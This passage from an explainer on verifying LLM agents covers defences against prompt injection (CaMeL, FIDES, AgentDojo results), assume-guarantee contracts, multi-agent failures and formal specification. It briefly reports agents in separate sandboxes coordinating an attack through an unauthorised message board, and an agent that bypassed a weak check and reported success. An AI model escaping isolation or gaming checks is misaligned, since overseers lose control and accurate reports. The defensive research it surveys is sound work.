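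Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and what share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Design | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary loop with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
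| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The attack counts leave out cases that the team judged harmless or wrongly scored, including some in which the attacker only changed the wording of a text. A count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, but planted text may still have had some effect.

With GPT-4o, FIDES with policies completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 42% for the ordinary loop with the same protection and 84% for the loop with none. Hiding variables therefore recovered 8 of the 42 percentage points lost to the protection. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the protected loop grew from 8 to 16 points. Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES with o1 came within 6.3% of the ordinary loop, but they measured this with the policies off, so the figure doesn't show how much the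 protection reduces task completion.

Garby and colleagues independently tested CaMeL and compared it with Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda. They used only the banking part of AgentDojo, with 16 tasks, nine attacks and three repetitions.

| Design | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
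| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

With so few tasks, the uncertainty is large, at about 27 percentage points either way for the 37.5% figures. Separating the two models stopped about 99% of the attacks by itself. The policies stopped the few that remained, but also cut the number of completed tasks nearly in half.

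The shop still needs policies. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack and found that 97 required a tool call or file that the program for the task would normally never include. Separation defeats those attacks almost automatically. Only the other 47 test the labels, and the fraudster's attempt to redirect a legitimate refund is an attack of that kind.

The separation seems to hurt stronger models less. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's original authors, tested CaMeL on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. It lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. However, they ran CaMeL without any policies, which were what caused the large loss in the banking test. Even if a stronger model writes a better program, the policy will still reject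 an account number that came from an email.

### When the next step depends on the email

The obvious objection to all these designs is that an agent often can't know what to do until it has read something. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response would solve it whatever the data is, and data dependent otherwise. "Send my last three emails to Ann" is data independent, because the agent can forward them without reading them, while "Do whatever is due today on my to-do list" is data dependent.

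By their count, data-dependent tasks make up only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but 43.8% of its banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks. This fits the steep losses on banking and Slack tasks when the ordinary loop had to obey policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that most of CaMeL's failures occurred because it committed to a plan before seeing the data. In some of the maintenance tasks, a helper agent could not find the requested records and returned those for a different machine or period. The main agent's program had already been written, and it kept running with the wrong records.

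Everyday work may contain more such tasks than AgentDojo does. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer workflows where plans have to change and some third-party instructions are helpful. An agent that treats everything it reads only as data will struggle with these workflows.

One reply from defenders of the designs is that the planner often needs very little information from untrusted text. To set up a meeting requested by email, FIDES can query the quarantined model for a yes or no on whether the email contains a request, check the answer, and then have the details extracted into a variable that goes straight to the calendar. This seems a good solution when there are only a few possible next steps. But Costa and colleagues did not include these restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests, so their results don't show how many more tasks the agent could complete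 with them.

Garby and colleagues prefer explicit exceptions. In LLMbda, a program can endorse an untrusted value, declaring it trusted from then on. The planner must write each endorsement before reading any untrusted data, and an auditor can find every endorsement in the program. Allowing endorsements raised Randori's task completion rate from 54.2% to 64.6% with MiMo-v2.5 and from 62.5% to 75% with Qwen3.7-plus.

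Endorsement also allowed the only two successful attacks on Randori. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent blocked the attack but also couldn't do the task when the file was genuine. Garby and colleagues consider this the limit of what labels can achieve, and Debenedetti and colleagues exclude the same case from the threats CaMeL is meant to stop.

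A person can decide such cases instead. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, so it makes sense to ask them only when a policy has blocked something. The shop will need a reviewer because an honest customer who has closed her old bank account will email a new account number, just as the fraudster does, and both numbers will carry the same label. The interpreter can only refuse both or refer both to staff, who could check by calling the phone number already in the shop's records.

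## Do guarantees about the parts add up to a guarantee about the whole?

A shop could prove that every path to a payment passes through an approval, put a checker in front of the payment tool, and label every value that comes from an email. Each of these protections has its own guarantee and assumptions, so the shop still has to work out what they establish together about a whole refund, from the customer's email to the money in her account.

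The standard method for this is assume-guarantee reasoning. Every part gets a contract, which pairs an assumption about what the part receives with a guarantee about what it then delivers. The step contracts in Lean4Agent have this form. The refund agent might have four:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | the email comes from the customer | the record has the order number she meant |
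| Lookup tool | the order number is the one she meant | the price and account belong to her order |
| Approval tool | the price and account belong to her order | a "yes" means that staff agreed to refund her order |
| Payment tool | a "yes" means that staff agreed to refund her order | the approved amount goes to the account on her order |

Each guarantee in the table supplies the assumption in the next row. If the email is genuine and all four parts meet their contracts, the customer gets the approved amount. Nobody has to analyse the four parts together, and a developer who replaces one of them only has to show that the new part meets the old contract.

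Guarantees about the parts are not enough if each one depends on the other. Suppose the planner is guaranteed to write accurate notes as long as its memory store is accurate, and the store is guaranteed to return accurate notes as long as the planner writes them. Both guarantees hold even if every note is false. The developer also has to show that the store starts out accurate and that each step keeps it accurate.

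### A model call in the chain

The reader is a language-model call, so its guarantee is usually a measured success rate, such as finding the right order number in 990 of 1,000 test emails. Suppose it returns 4471 instead of 4417. The lookup tool finds the price and account for order 4471, a member of staff approves the details shown on screen, and the money goes to the wrong customer. None of the other three parts has broken its contract, because each contract applies only when its assumption holds.

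The shop's firm rule still holds despite this mistake, because its proof doesn't depend on what a model returns. Any guarantee that depends on the reader can fail as often as the reader makes mistakes.

These error rates add up. Suppose an agent needs 20 correct steps and each step succeeds 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.818

or 81.8%. If nobody knows whether the errors are independent, the shop can still add the failure rates. In 10,000 runs each step fails in 100, which makes 2,000 errors in total, and these can spoil at most 2,000 runs. The failure rate is therefore at most 20%. It reaches 20% if no two errors ever occur in the same run, and it falls to 1% if all 20 steps always fail together.

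A chain in which every step has to succeed fails less often when its steps make errors on the same runs, but shared errors make a group of reviewers less reliable.

The 99% is uncertain, because ten errors in 1,000 tests are compatible with a true success rate from about 98.2% to 99.5%. Across that range, the chance that 20 independent steps all succeed runs from roughly 70% to 90%. And if the shop tested the planner only on correct records, the planner's success rate doesn't measure how well it handles the reader's mistakes.

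### Consistent parts, inconsistent whole

Error rates count each output as right or wrong by itself, but some faults exist only in how outputs relate to each other. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) measures one such fault in agents whose components estimate probabilities.

Suppose one component of the refund agent estimates a 0.3 probability that a claim is fraudulent, and another estimates a 0.8 probability that the same claim is legitimate. Each number is a valid probability on its own, but if every claim is either fraudulent or legitimate, the two must add up to 1, and these add up to 1.1. If the shop's code sends a claim to an investigator when the first number is at least 0.3 and recommends payment when the second is at least 0.8, it would do both for this claim.

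Kotawala's measure, the compositional residual, is the distance from the agent's numbers to the nearest consistent set. On a graph with fraud on one axis and legitimacy on the other, the consistent pairs form the line on which the two add up to 1. The nearest point on that line removes half of the excess 0.1 from each number, which gives 0.25 and 0.75. The residual is

√((0.30 − 0.25)² + (0.80 − 0.75)²) ≈ 0.071

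Replacing the agent's numbers with the nearest consistent ones removes the inconsistency. Kotawala proves that this never increases the total squared error, provided that the true probabilities obey the same constraint. The replacement can still make an individual number less accurate. If the true probability of fraud is 0.3, it moves the fraud estimate away from 0.3, although the total squared error falls from 0.01 to 0.005. If the true probability is 0.9, the total squared error falls only from 0.85 to 0.845, so the agent's numbers are consistent but still far from the true probabilities.

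The main theorem gives the condition under which checking each component is enough. It assumes that each question belongs to one component and that the agent copies that component's answer. Under those assumptions, consistent components guarantee a consistent whole for every input if and only if every combination of locally consistent answers is also jointly consistent. The fraud example fails this condition. Each component may return any number from 0 to 1, so the possible pairs fill a square, but the consistent pairs form only a diagonal line across it. Separate limits on the two numbers can't guarantee a consistent pair unless they fix both in advance, so the shop needs a contract about the pair.

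The system could instead have both components answer both questions, make each component's answers consistent, and average them. The averaged answers would also be consistent, because the average of two points on the line is on the line. But this takes the extra model calls that dividing the questions between the components was supposed to avoid.

Kotawala tested how often the fault occurs by giving sets of linked forecasting questions to four smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. He made each model's own answers consistent, then created 1,876 combined forecasts by taking the answer to each question from a randomly chosen model.

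| Link between the questions | Share of combined forecasts that were inconsistent |
|---|---|
| exactly one of several outcomes will happen | 94% |
| one question is the negation of the other | 66% |
| the third question is "A or B" | 43% |
| the third question is "A and B" | 33% |

Stronger models made the inconsistencies smaller but not less frequent. With a panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 97.8% of the forecasts in which exactly one outcome could happen were inconsistent, though the average residual fell from 0.118 to 0.072. Using a single model for every component didn't remove the inconsistencies either. Four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 still produced 22% to 60% of the original residual, depending on the type of link.

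Kotawala also tried to fix the fault by asking a language model to reconcile the answers. This cut the average residual from 0.214 to 0.028, but 15% of the forecasts remained above 0.05. The mathematical repair removed the residual almost completely in about a millisecond, though it had the advantage of receiving the exact constraint, which the language model had to infer from the text. Without the repair, a strong reasoning model produced no inconsistent forecasts in 200 attempts when it could consult the other models repeatedly and submit the final numbers itself. This took about 6.7 calls per question.

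How much the fault matters depends on how the numbers are used. In a betting simulation that used the raw numbers to divide the stakes, the repair clearly improved the winnings, but it made almost no difference with betting rules that already forced the probabilities to add up. The refund agent's two thresholds use the raw numbers, so the shop would have reason to repair those numbers.

Someone also has to state the constraint. "Fraudulent" and "legitimate" are opposites only if the shop defines them that way, and an honest customer who is mistaken about the warranty may be neither. Most of the experiments were simulations that assigned questions to models at random. In a smaller test with 20 sets of questions, a planner chose which model answered each question. The average residual was about half the size it was under random assignment, but all 20 forecasts were still inconsistent.

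### Separate contracts for intent, environment and motion

Contracts can also include probabilities. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) call for agents with three separately certified layers. Their example is a care-home robot that a caregiver has asked to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and leave residents undisturbed during rest periods.

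Before the robot moves, the user layer checks the plan against the request and the home's policies, and would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours. The operational layer then uses sensor data to check whether the robot is certified to act in current conditions, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The functional layer controls movement and force while the robot works, and stops it if a resident steps into the corridor.

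Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could replace these layers because the information arrives at different times. Nobody can tell from the plan alone whether the corridor is clear, or from one look at the corridor whether the robot will hit someone a minute later. Any design with fewer certified stages, they argue, must leave one of these questions unanswered or contain the missing stages in hidden form. Allowing hidden stages makes the claim weaker than the title suggests, since one program that ran all three checks in order would count as having three layers. Their case is strongest for robots, because the refund agent needs checks on the request and on the current state of the order but has no movement to control.

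The system's safety bound comes from the same addition as the 20% figure. Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers meet their guarantees. The system is safe if all three do. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the three failure rates, so

P(safe) ≥ 1 − (1 − p_U) − (1 − p_O) − (1 − p_F) = p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

For illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the robot is safe at least 77% of the time. This holds whether or not the layers' failures are related. An exact formula is also available:

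P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

Here p_O|U is the probability that the operational layer meets its guarantee when the user layer has met its own, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional layer meets its guarantee when both other layers have met theirs. Bensalem and colleagues assume that the user layer removes many plans that would cause trouble later, so they set these probabilities to 0.94 and 0.96, which gives a combined probability of 85.7%.

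Between these two formulas they give another, which adds the chances that two layers fail together to the 77%. At 2% for each of the three pairs, it yields 83.0%. They present this as a lower bound, but their own figures contradict it. The exact count is

P(safe) = p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 + P(two fail, summed over pairs) − P(all three fail)

With a 0.4% chance that all three fail, this gives 82.6%, which is below the supposed lower bound. The formula without the last term always overstates safety by exactly the chance that all three layers fail together. This omission matters because several layers may use the same language model, and Bensalem and colleagues themselves warn that one fault in that model could make them all fail.

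The 85.7% doesn't fit these figures either, although both formulas are exact. If the first two layers fail together 2% of the time, p_O|U is about 0.916, not 0.94, so the two results describe different hypothetical robots. The 77% floor holds for the stated rates.

Nobody yet knows the rates for a real agent. Standard statistical methods assume independent samples, but each step in a run depends on the steps before it. A new language model would also require new measurements. Bensalem and colleagues accept both points and describe the bounds as a target for certification, not as certificates anyone could use today.

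Even with good measurements, a weak layer would limit the whole system. If failing sensors reduced the operational layer to 75%, the floor would drop to 62%, and raising the other two layers to 99% would only raise it to 73%. The robot could never be safe more than 75% of the time, because all three layers have to succeed.

The proposal covers a single agent that takes instructions from a person. To handle messages from other agents, it would need another layer that traces each instruction back to someone with the authority to give it.

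### How systems of several agents fail

Components can each work as designed and still cause an accident together, so *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes that checking the parts cannot replace checking the system. The largest record of failures in systems of several language-model agents is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It covers seven open-source systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, and sorts the failures into 14 types in three categories.

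The paper's percentages changed between versions as the collection of traces grew, and later work such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still uses the older ones.

| Category | Example | Early version, over 200 traces | Later version, 1,642 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | an agent repeats a step it has already finished | 41.77% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | an agent doesn't ask about an unclear request | 36.94% | 32.3% |
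| Checking the task | an agent approves a wrong result | 21.30% | 23.5% |

These are shares of the recorded failures, not of the runs. A language model labelled the larger collection, so the later figures depend partly on how accurate its labels are. The order of the categories was the same in both versions.

Repeated steps are the largest category, at 15.7% of the failures. That should be encouraging for compositional design, because ordinary code can count rounds or record which steps are finished. But the study doesn't compare the same systems with and without such code, so it can't show how many failures better orchestration would prevent.

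"Misalignment between agents" also includes drifting off the task, which a single agent can do too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists the share of each failure type, and several of its figures are identical to those of Cemri and colleagues. Withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input together make up less than 3% on that list. Messages that never arrive seem to be a smaller problem than messages that agents receive but mishandle.

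Other failures appear when agents belong to different people and keep their information private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes agents that never discover that another agent has the ability they need. Some of the failure types that Cemri and colleagues found, such as a lost conversation history, don't arise in that setting because they can occur only when agents share a process. A developer therefore can't assume that a list of failures from one system applies to a system organised differently.

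Isolation between agents is also an assumption, and it can fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes coordinated an attack on Hugging Face through an unauthorised message board.

### A check for each subtask

Checking each component's output before the next one uses it can keep errors from accumulating. Suppose a check at each of the 20 steps catches nine in ten errors, never rejects a correct result, and has the step redone whenever it finds an error. About 0.1% of accepted results are then wrong, instead of 1%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 results are correct rises from 81.8% to about 98%. The gain is smaller if the second attempt repeats the first mistake, or if the check misses the kinds of errors the step tends to make.

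*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VERIMAP, a system built around such checks. A language model acts as the planner. It divides the task into a graph of subtasks, specifies the inputs and outputs of each one, and writes the tests that each result must pass. Some tests are short Python programs that check, for example, whether a result is a number in the right range. Others are written instructions for a second model that evaluates the result.

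A cheaper model then carries out each subtask without seeing the overall task. If its result fails any test, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to three attempts by default. If the last attempt also fails, the planner reads the trace and writes a new plan.

Xu and colleagues compared VERIMAP with a single agent, a planner that used no checks, and a planner whose checker received only the subtask's instructions. GPT-4.1 was both the single agent and the planner, and GPT-4o mini carried out the subtasks.

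| Tasks | Single agent | Planner, no checks | Planner, general checks | VERIMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several articles | 68.40% | 67.00% | 77.60% | 78.20% |
| Short programs | 90.24% | 78.88% | 88.96% | 93.92% |
| Harder programs | 36.49% | 28.38% | 28.38% | 40.54% |
| School mathematics | 91.80% | 57.20% | 87.00% | 93.60% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40.80% | 21.40% | 29.00% | 41.20% |

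Splitting a task into subtasks can greatly reduce an agent's accuracy. GPT-4o mini solved 90.00% of school mathematics problems alone, but only 57.20% when GPT-4.1, a stronger model, split them into subtasks for it. Adding the tests raised the share above 90.00%. On olympiad problems, however, the full VERIMAP system scored only 0.4 percentage points higher than a single GPT-4.1 agent.

Results with other planners were mixed. With OpenAI's o3 as planner, VERIMAP solved 68.40% of the olympiad problems, compared with 58.60% for o3 alone. But on the questions about articles, it did worse than the planner with general checks, by 10 points with o3 and by 14.4 points with Claude Sonnet 4. Xu and colleagues suggest that planning may be harder than answering for a model that already answers such questions well. That could explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 84.40% alone, but not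 for o3, which scored 31.80% alone. Another possible reason is that nearly all the tests for these questions were written instructions for a model, while most tests for programs and mathematics were code.

VERIMAP also lacks the last step of an assume-guarantee argument, a proof that results which pass all the tests will together solve the original task. The planner writes both the subtasks and the tests, so if the subtasks omit the requirement that a refund go to the account on record, the tests probably will too.

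Developers can write some checks themselves and reuse them on every run. *Maat* (2026) describes ordinary code that checks each handover between agents for missing fields and changed names or numbers. In the refund agent, this would catch an order number that changed between the lookup and the payment. It would miss the reader's 4471, because every later part would use the same number. To catch that mistake, the code would have to look for the number in the customer's email.

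## How do we know that the formal rules say what people mean?

A run can satisfy the refund rule, (not refund) W approve, even if a member of staff approves a refund for order 4417 and the agent then pays one on order 4471. The version for Agent-C closed this gap by matching the order and the amount. In temporal logic, the corrected rule is:

for every order x and amount a: (not refund(x, a)) W approve(x, a)

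The words "for every" must apply to the whole formula. If a developer instead wrote "no refund on any order until there is an approval for some order", the rule would mention orders but mean the same as the old one.

This still allows two payments on one approval, and a ban on second refunds for the same order would also turn away a customer who bought two kettles and reports the second one broken a week after the first. What the shop wants may be a limit on the money:

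for every order x, at every step: total refunded on x ≤ total approved for x

The approved total is zero until someone approves a refund, so this version also rules out early payments.

| Run | Original rule | Rule with order and amount | Rule on totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve £40 for 4417, refund £40 on 4471 | satisfied | violated | violated |
| approve £40 for 4417, refund £40 on 4417 twice | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
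| approve £20, refund £20, approve £20, refund £20, all on 4417 | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| approve £40 for 4417, refund £40 on 4417 to a fraudster's account | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

The shop wants to allow the third run and forbid the fourth, but none of the rules mentions the bank account. The rule on totals has other gaps. An employee who clicks "approve" twice by mistake raises the limit to £80, and a customer may already have got her money back from her card company. The shop can add a condition for each of these cases once somebody thinks of it, provided the agent has the data. A proof won't reveal a missing condition, because it only shows that the agent follows the rule as written.

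### Translating a policy into logic

Few shop managers can write such formulas, so a language model might translate the returns policy for them. In 2024 Zuo and colleagues tested this kind of translation with *Planetarium*, a benchmark of simple planning problems. A model reads an English description of each problem and writes it in PDDL, a notation that planning programs use for a starting position and a goal. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% followed PDDL's grammar, but only 24.8% described the right problem.

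Dantas and colleagues give a range of 24.8% to 34.2% for correct meaning on this benchmark and call specification the bottleneck of the whole field. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest. But a grammar check still can't show that a translation is right, whichever model wrote it.

Lean4Agent, from 2026, gives a more favourable picture, though it measures different things. It found errors in only 2.47% of the 1,460 conditions that a model had written for agent workflows. But the chance of an error grows with the number of rules in a policy, as it does with the number of steps in a run. If each of 20 rules independently had a 2.47% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong rule would be about 39%. The 2.47% also includes only errors that reviewers noticed, and they would miss any that came from a misunderstanding they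 shared with the model.

*FCP* (2026) shows how such a misunderstanding can survive. FCP is a method for checking code that language models write. It turns a request into formal requirements, tests the code against them within a limited range of inputs, called the scope, and then tries to prove the results for all inputs. It separates conformance, meaning the code meets the formal requirements, from fidelity, meaning the requirements match the request.

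The results for conformance were good. Of 1,535 requirements that had passed the limited tests, 1,517 also had a full proof, 11 had a proof up to some bound, and 7 failed. Together, the tests and proofs flagged all 72 bugs the researchers had planted. One of those bugs, in a program that limits how often users can make requests, appeared only after six calls and had escaped the limited tests.

In a task about gift cards, two formalizers translated the request into formal rules, and both misread it in the same way. The models' code then passed every proof under both translations. A second translation is a useful check when its mistakes differ from those in the first, but here the agreement was misleading.

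### Questions about particular cases

A manager who can't read logic can still judge an example. If the policy says "no refund without approval", the translator could ask her whether the agent may pay £40 twice after one approval of £40. The translator can then use her answer to choose between two formulas without showing her either one. This works best when the question describes a complete case, because a question like "Is one approval enough?" is as ambiguous as the policy.

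Splitting the policy into smaller rules also helps. The shop could have separate rules for the order number, the amount, the account and repeated payments, and someone could compare each with the sentence it came from. When a check fails, the developer then knows which rule to look at. In an *FCP* task about retrying failed payments, the proofs covered every requirement except one rule that conflicted with the rest. Someone reviewing each rule separately could easily miss such a conflict, so somebody also has to check the rules together.

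The hardest part is finding cases worth asking about. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a tool that can find some of them automatically. The tool checks rules written in CEL (Common Expression Language), which developers use to specify, for example, which programs may run on a company's live servers. Google released it in August 2026 because AI agents now write and revise such rules, and an agent can write a rule that passes every existing test but fails on other inputs.

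The tool translates a rule into logic and gives it to Z3, an SMT solver of the kind that Agent-C uses. To check that a condition always holds, a solver looks for an input that makes it false. In one of Google's examples, an engineer assumes that every request uses either a low or a high port number (ports are numbered channels for network traffic):

`request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80`

The two bars mean "or". Tests with ports 22, 80 and 8080 would all pass, but the solver returns port 81 as a counterexample. If it had found no counterexample, the condition would hold for every whole number, including untested ones.

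The tool can also compare two rules. Suppose a policy allows ports 80 and 443 on live servers, and an agent shortens it to this:

`is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`

Because "and" (`&&`) binds more tightly than "or", the requirement of a live server now applies only to port 80. The solver finds the difference, a request to port 443 on a server that isn't live. Google presents this as a way to check an AI's revision against the original rule. The same comparison could also show where two translations of one English sentence differ, so that the system could ask a clarifying question, such as whether a test server should accept port 443. It would not have caught the mistake about gift cards, because both translations contained it.

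Developers can also state an invariant, a condition that a policy must never break. In Google's example, the policy must refuse any request with no approval and no administrator behind it. But the policy's first line lets privileged programs access live servers without checking for either, so the solver returns a request that has neither and that the policy would still allow.

For the refund agent, suppose the payment rule is:

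`approval.answer == "yes" && refund.amount == approval.amount`

The shop's invariant might be that the rule never permits a payment without a "yes". The tool would verify this, even though the rule doesn't check order numbers. If the shop added the invariant that the rule never permits a payment when the two order numbers differ, the tool would report a violation, perhaps with 4417 and 4471 as the example. The solver searches all inputs, but only for violations of invariants that somebody has written.

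The guarantee also has technical limits. If a possible violation depends on a custom function that the tool can't translate, the tool returns "Inconclusive". Developers can also limit how deeply the tool examines nested data, which reduces computation but may leave deeper cases unchecked. Such limits can matter, since *FCP* found that four of its own bounded verdicts were false. A CEL condition applies only to the data it receives, so other code has to record past approvals and supply them correctly.

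People can also test what a specification means by running it. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains models to write executable postconditions, conditions on a program's result that a computer can evaluate. A shop could run such a condition on last year's refunds and look at each case where the result differed from the staff's decision. Proving that such a condition is equivalent to another statement of the requirement is harder for harder problems. In *AuXSpec*, these proofs needed a median of 5 intermediate results on easy problems and 21 on hard ones.

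### Cheaper proofs, careful specifications

Until recently, proofs took so much work that most developers avoided them. The standard example is seL4, a verified kernel (the central part of an operating system). According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), seL4's 8,700 lines of C required about 165,000 lines of proof. When the team later added one feature, updating the proofs took about a person-year.

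AI agents have sharply reduced this labour. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes agents that wrote about 125,000 lines of proof for cryptographic software, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of the original code. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents a system that wrote a new proof for a library used in the messaging app Signal. Three people had earlier spent five months verifying the same library. The AI system was given the top-level contracts, so it did not have to decide what the library should guarantee.

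Google DeepMind applied its AlphaProof Code system to the protocol that encrypts Signal's messages. The announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), describes a proof that runs from the protocol's core security properties down to the machine instructions. The proof is over three million lines long according to the announcement, and about 6.5 million according to press accounts of the technical paper. The work took four weeks.

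ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that researchers and several models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and that human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them automatically. Finally, agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for human attention.

As a test, the team put two old bugs back into separate copies of the program. In both cases, the system proved that the faulty version broke a security property. This is good evidence that the specifications are strong enough to rule out at least those two kinds of fault.

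EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind verified a small test program linked to Signal's library. The proof covers setting up one-to-one conversations and exchanging messages, but not generating keys. It also depends on about 26,000 lines, 0.4% of the 6.5 million total, that state the security goals and define how the processor works. People have to trust these lines, and a mistake in them could change what the theorem means.

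The Signal team spent more effort on specifications than on proofs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes the paper's main lesson, that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Signal was a favourable case for specification, because cryptographers have worked for decades on exact definitions of secrecy. A shop's returns policy is much shorter, but it has no comparable literature behind it.

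Other projects had similar trouble with specifications. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof, written with AI agents, about a small operating system. The slowest part was changing existing specifications, because each change affected many other files. When the team tried to prove that a program would print "hello world" correctly, they found that their descriptions of the system's basic operations were too weak to prove it. They had to find such gaps one at a time.

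A failed proof at least reveals a gap. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports more worrying faults in security software that AI agents wrote and verified. An encoder worked for only one of its possible settings, and a routine for producing keys had two parts swapped, yet both passed every proof. In another case, the agent bypassed a weak check and reported success. People found what the proofs had missed when they reviewed the specifications, compared outputs with published correct answers, and connected the software to other programs.

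Gaps in a specification matter more when an agent writes code to satisfy it, because the agent may find a solution that meets the wording but not the purpose. *SWE-Proof* (2026) compares several specifications for the same one-line repair. Verification took 3.5 seconds when the specification described only the object under repair, and 19.9 seconds when it also covered permissions and the different ways the operation could end. The fuller specification was harder to write, but it was also harder to satisfy with code that missed its purpose. The extra seconds wouldn't matter to the shop, but someone would still have to decide what the fuller specification should cover.

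### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Some researchers hope to use specifications and proofs against much larger dangers than a mistaken refund. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed an approach with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

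The refund agent offers a small version. Its world model would include the orchestration code, the payment system, and the ways in which staff and customers can respond. The rule on totals would be the specification, and a model checker could act as the verifier. If the proof shows that no run in the model breaks the rule, a harmful refund can occur only in a run that departs from the model or in one that the rule permits, so

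P(harm) ≤ P(run departs from the model) + P(harm that the rule permits)

Suppose that in 10,000 runs, 20 depart from the formal model because a staff member issues a refund outside the system, and in 30 the rule permits a refund to a fraudster's account. There could be up to 50 harmful refunds even with a perfect proof. A better formal model or specification could reduce that number, but a better verifier would not.

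Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also from 2024, focuses on the world model. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and that we have no usable rules of this kind for biology or the rest of the physical world. At best, he says, a proof would cover a rough approximation over a short time. The threats people fear most would be too complex to model, and nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He also doubts that advances in AI will solve these problems in time.

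Defenders reply that proofs are valuable even when they don't cover the whole world. A proof lets anyone check the design of a computer chip, so buyers don't have to trust the company that designed it. Engineers can also combine proven designs into larger proven systems. Defenders also see the work of proving a design as a one-time effort that can be spread over every later use.

This is a strong reply for chips and software, which people design to behave predictably. It is weaker for the physical world, because a proof about a chip's design doesn't show that the factory made the chip correctly. The effort is also one-time only if the system stays the same, as the person-year spent repairing seL4's proofs shows. Agents can now do much of that repair, but a new feature may need a new specification as well as a new proof.

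The Signal proof is relevant to Dickson's doubt about progress in AI because it suggests that AI can greatly reduce the work of proving things about software, and the proof extends down to machine code. But it did not require a model of a human body or a city, so it does not answer his main objection.

*please measure verification burden* warns that such plans can go wrong in two ways. They may assume that proof takes little work and rely on it everywhere, until the work becomes impossible to complete, or assume that it always takes too much work and omit it even where it would be well worth the effort. Proof seems worthwhile for the payment tool, because the tool has few actions and keeps exact records. The care-home robot is a harder case, because its safety depends on what a resident in the corridor does next.

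### Do undecidable statements get in the way?

A different objection comes from logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose rules a program can check, has arithmetical statements that it can neither prove nor refute. In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono (2026) extends this idea to every sufficiently expressive "finite syntactic system", a category that he says includes AI systems, security mechanisms and formal verifiers. He claims that no such system can derive every true statement about its own limits.

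The draft has a serious fault: it says that a program can always decide whether a statement is derivable by listing all possible derivations. There may be infinitely many, so the program will eventually find a derivation if one exists, but may search forever if none does. In systems expressive enough for Gödel's argument, derivability is undecidable. Buono mentions that the standard Gödelian argument would also lead to his conclusion, so the fault may be repairable, but the repaired result would be close to the one Gödel proved.

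Even a correct version would have little effect on the refund rule. It would show only that the verifier cannot settle some self-referential statement. The search of the repaired refund design did settle the shop's rule, ending after seven pairs. A search of any finite graph must also end, although a very large graph may take too long in practice.

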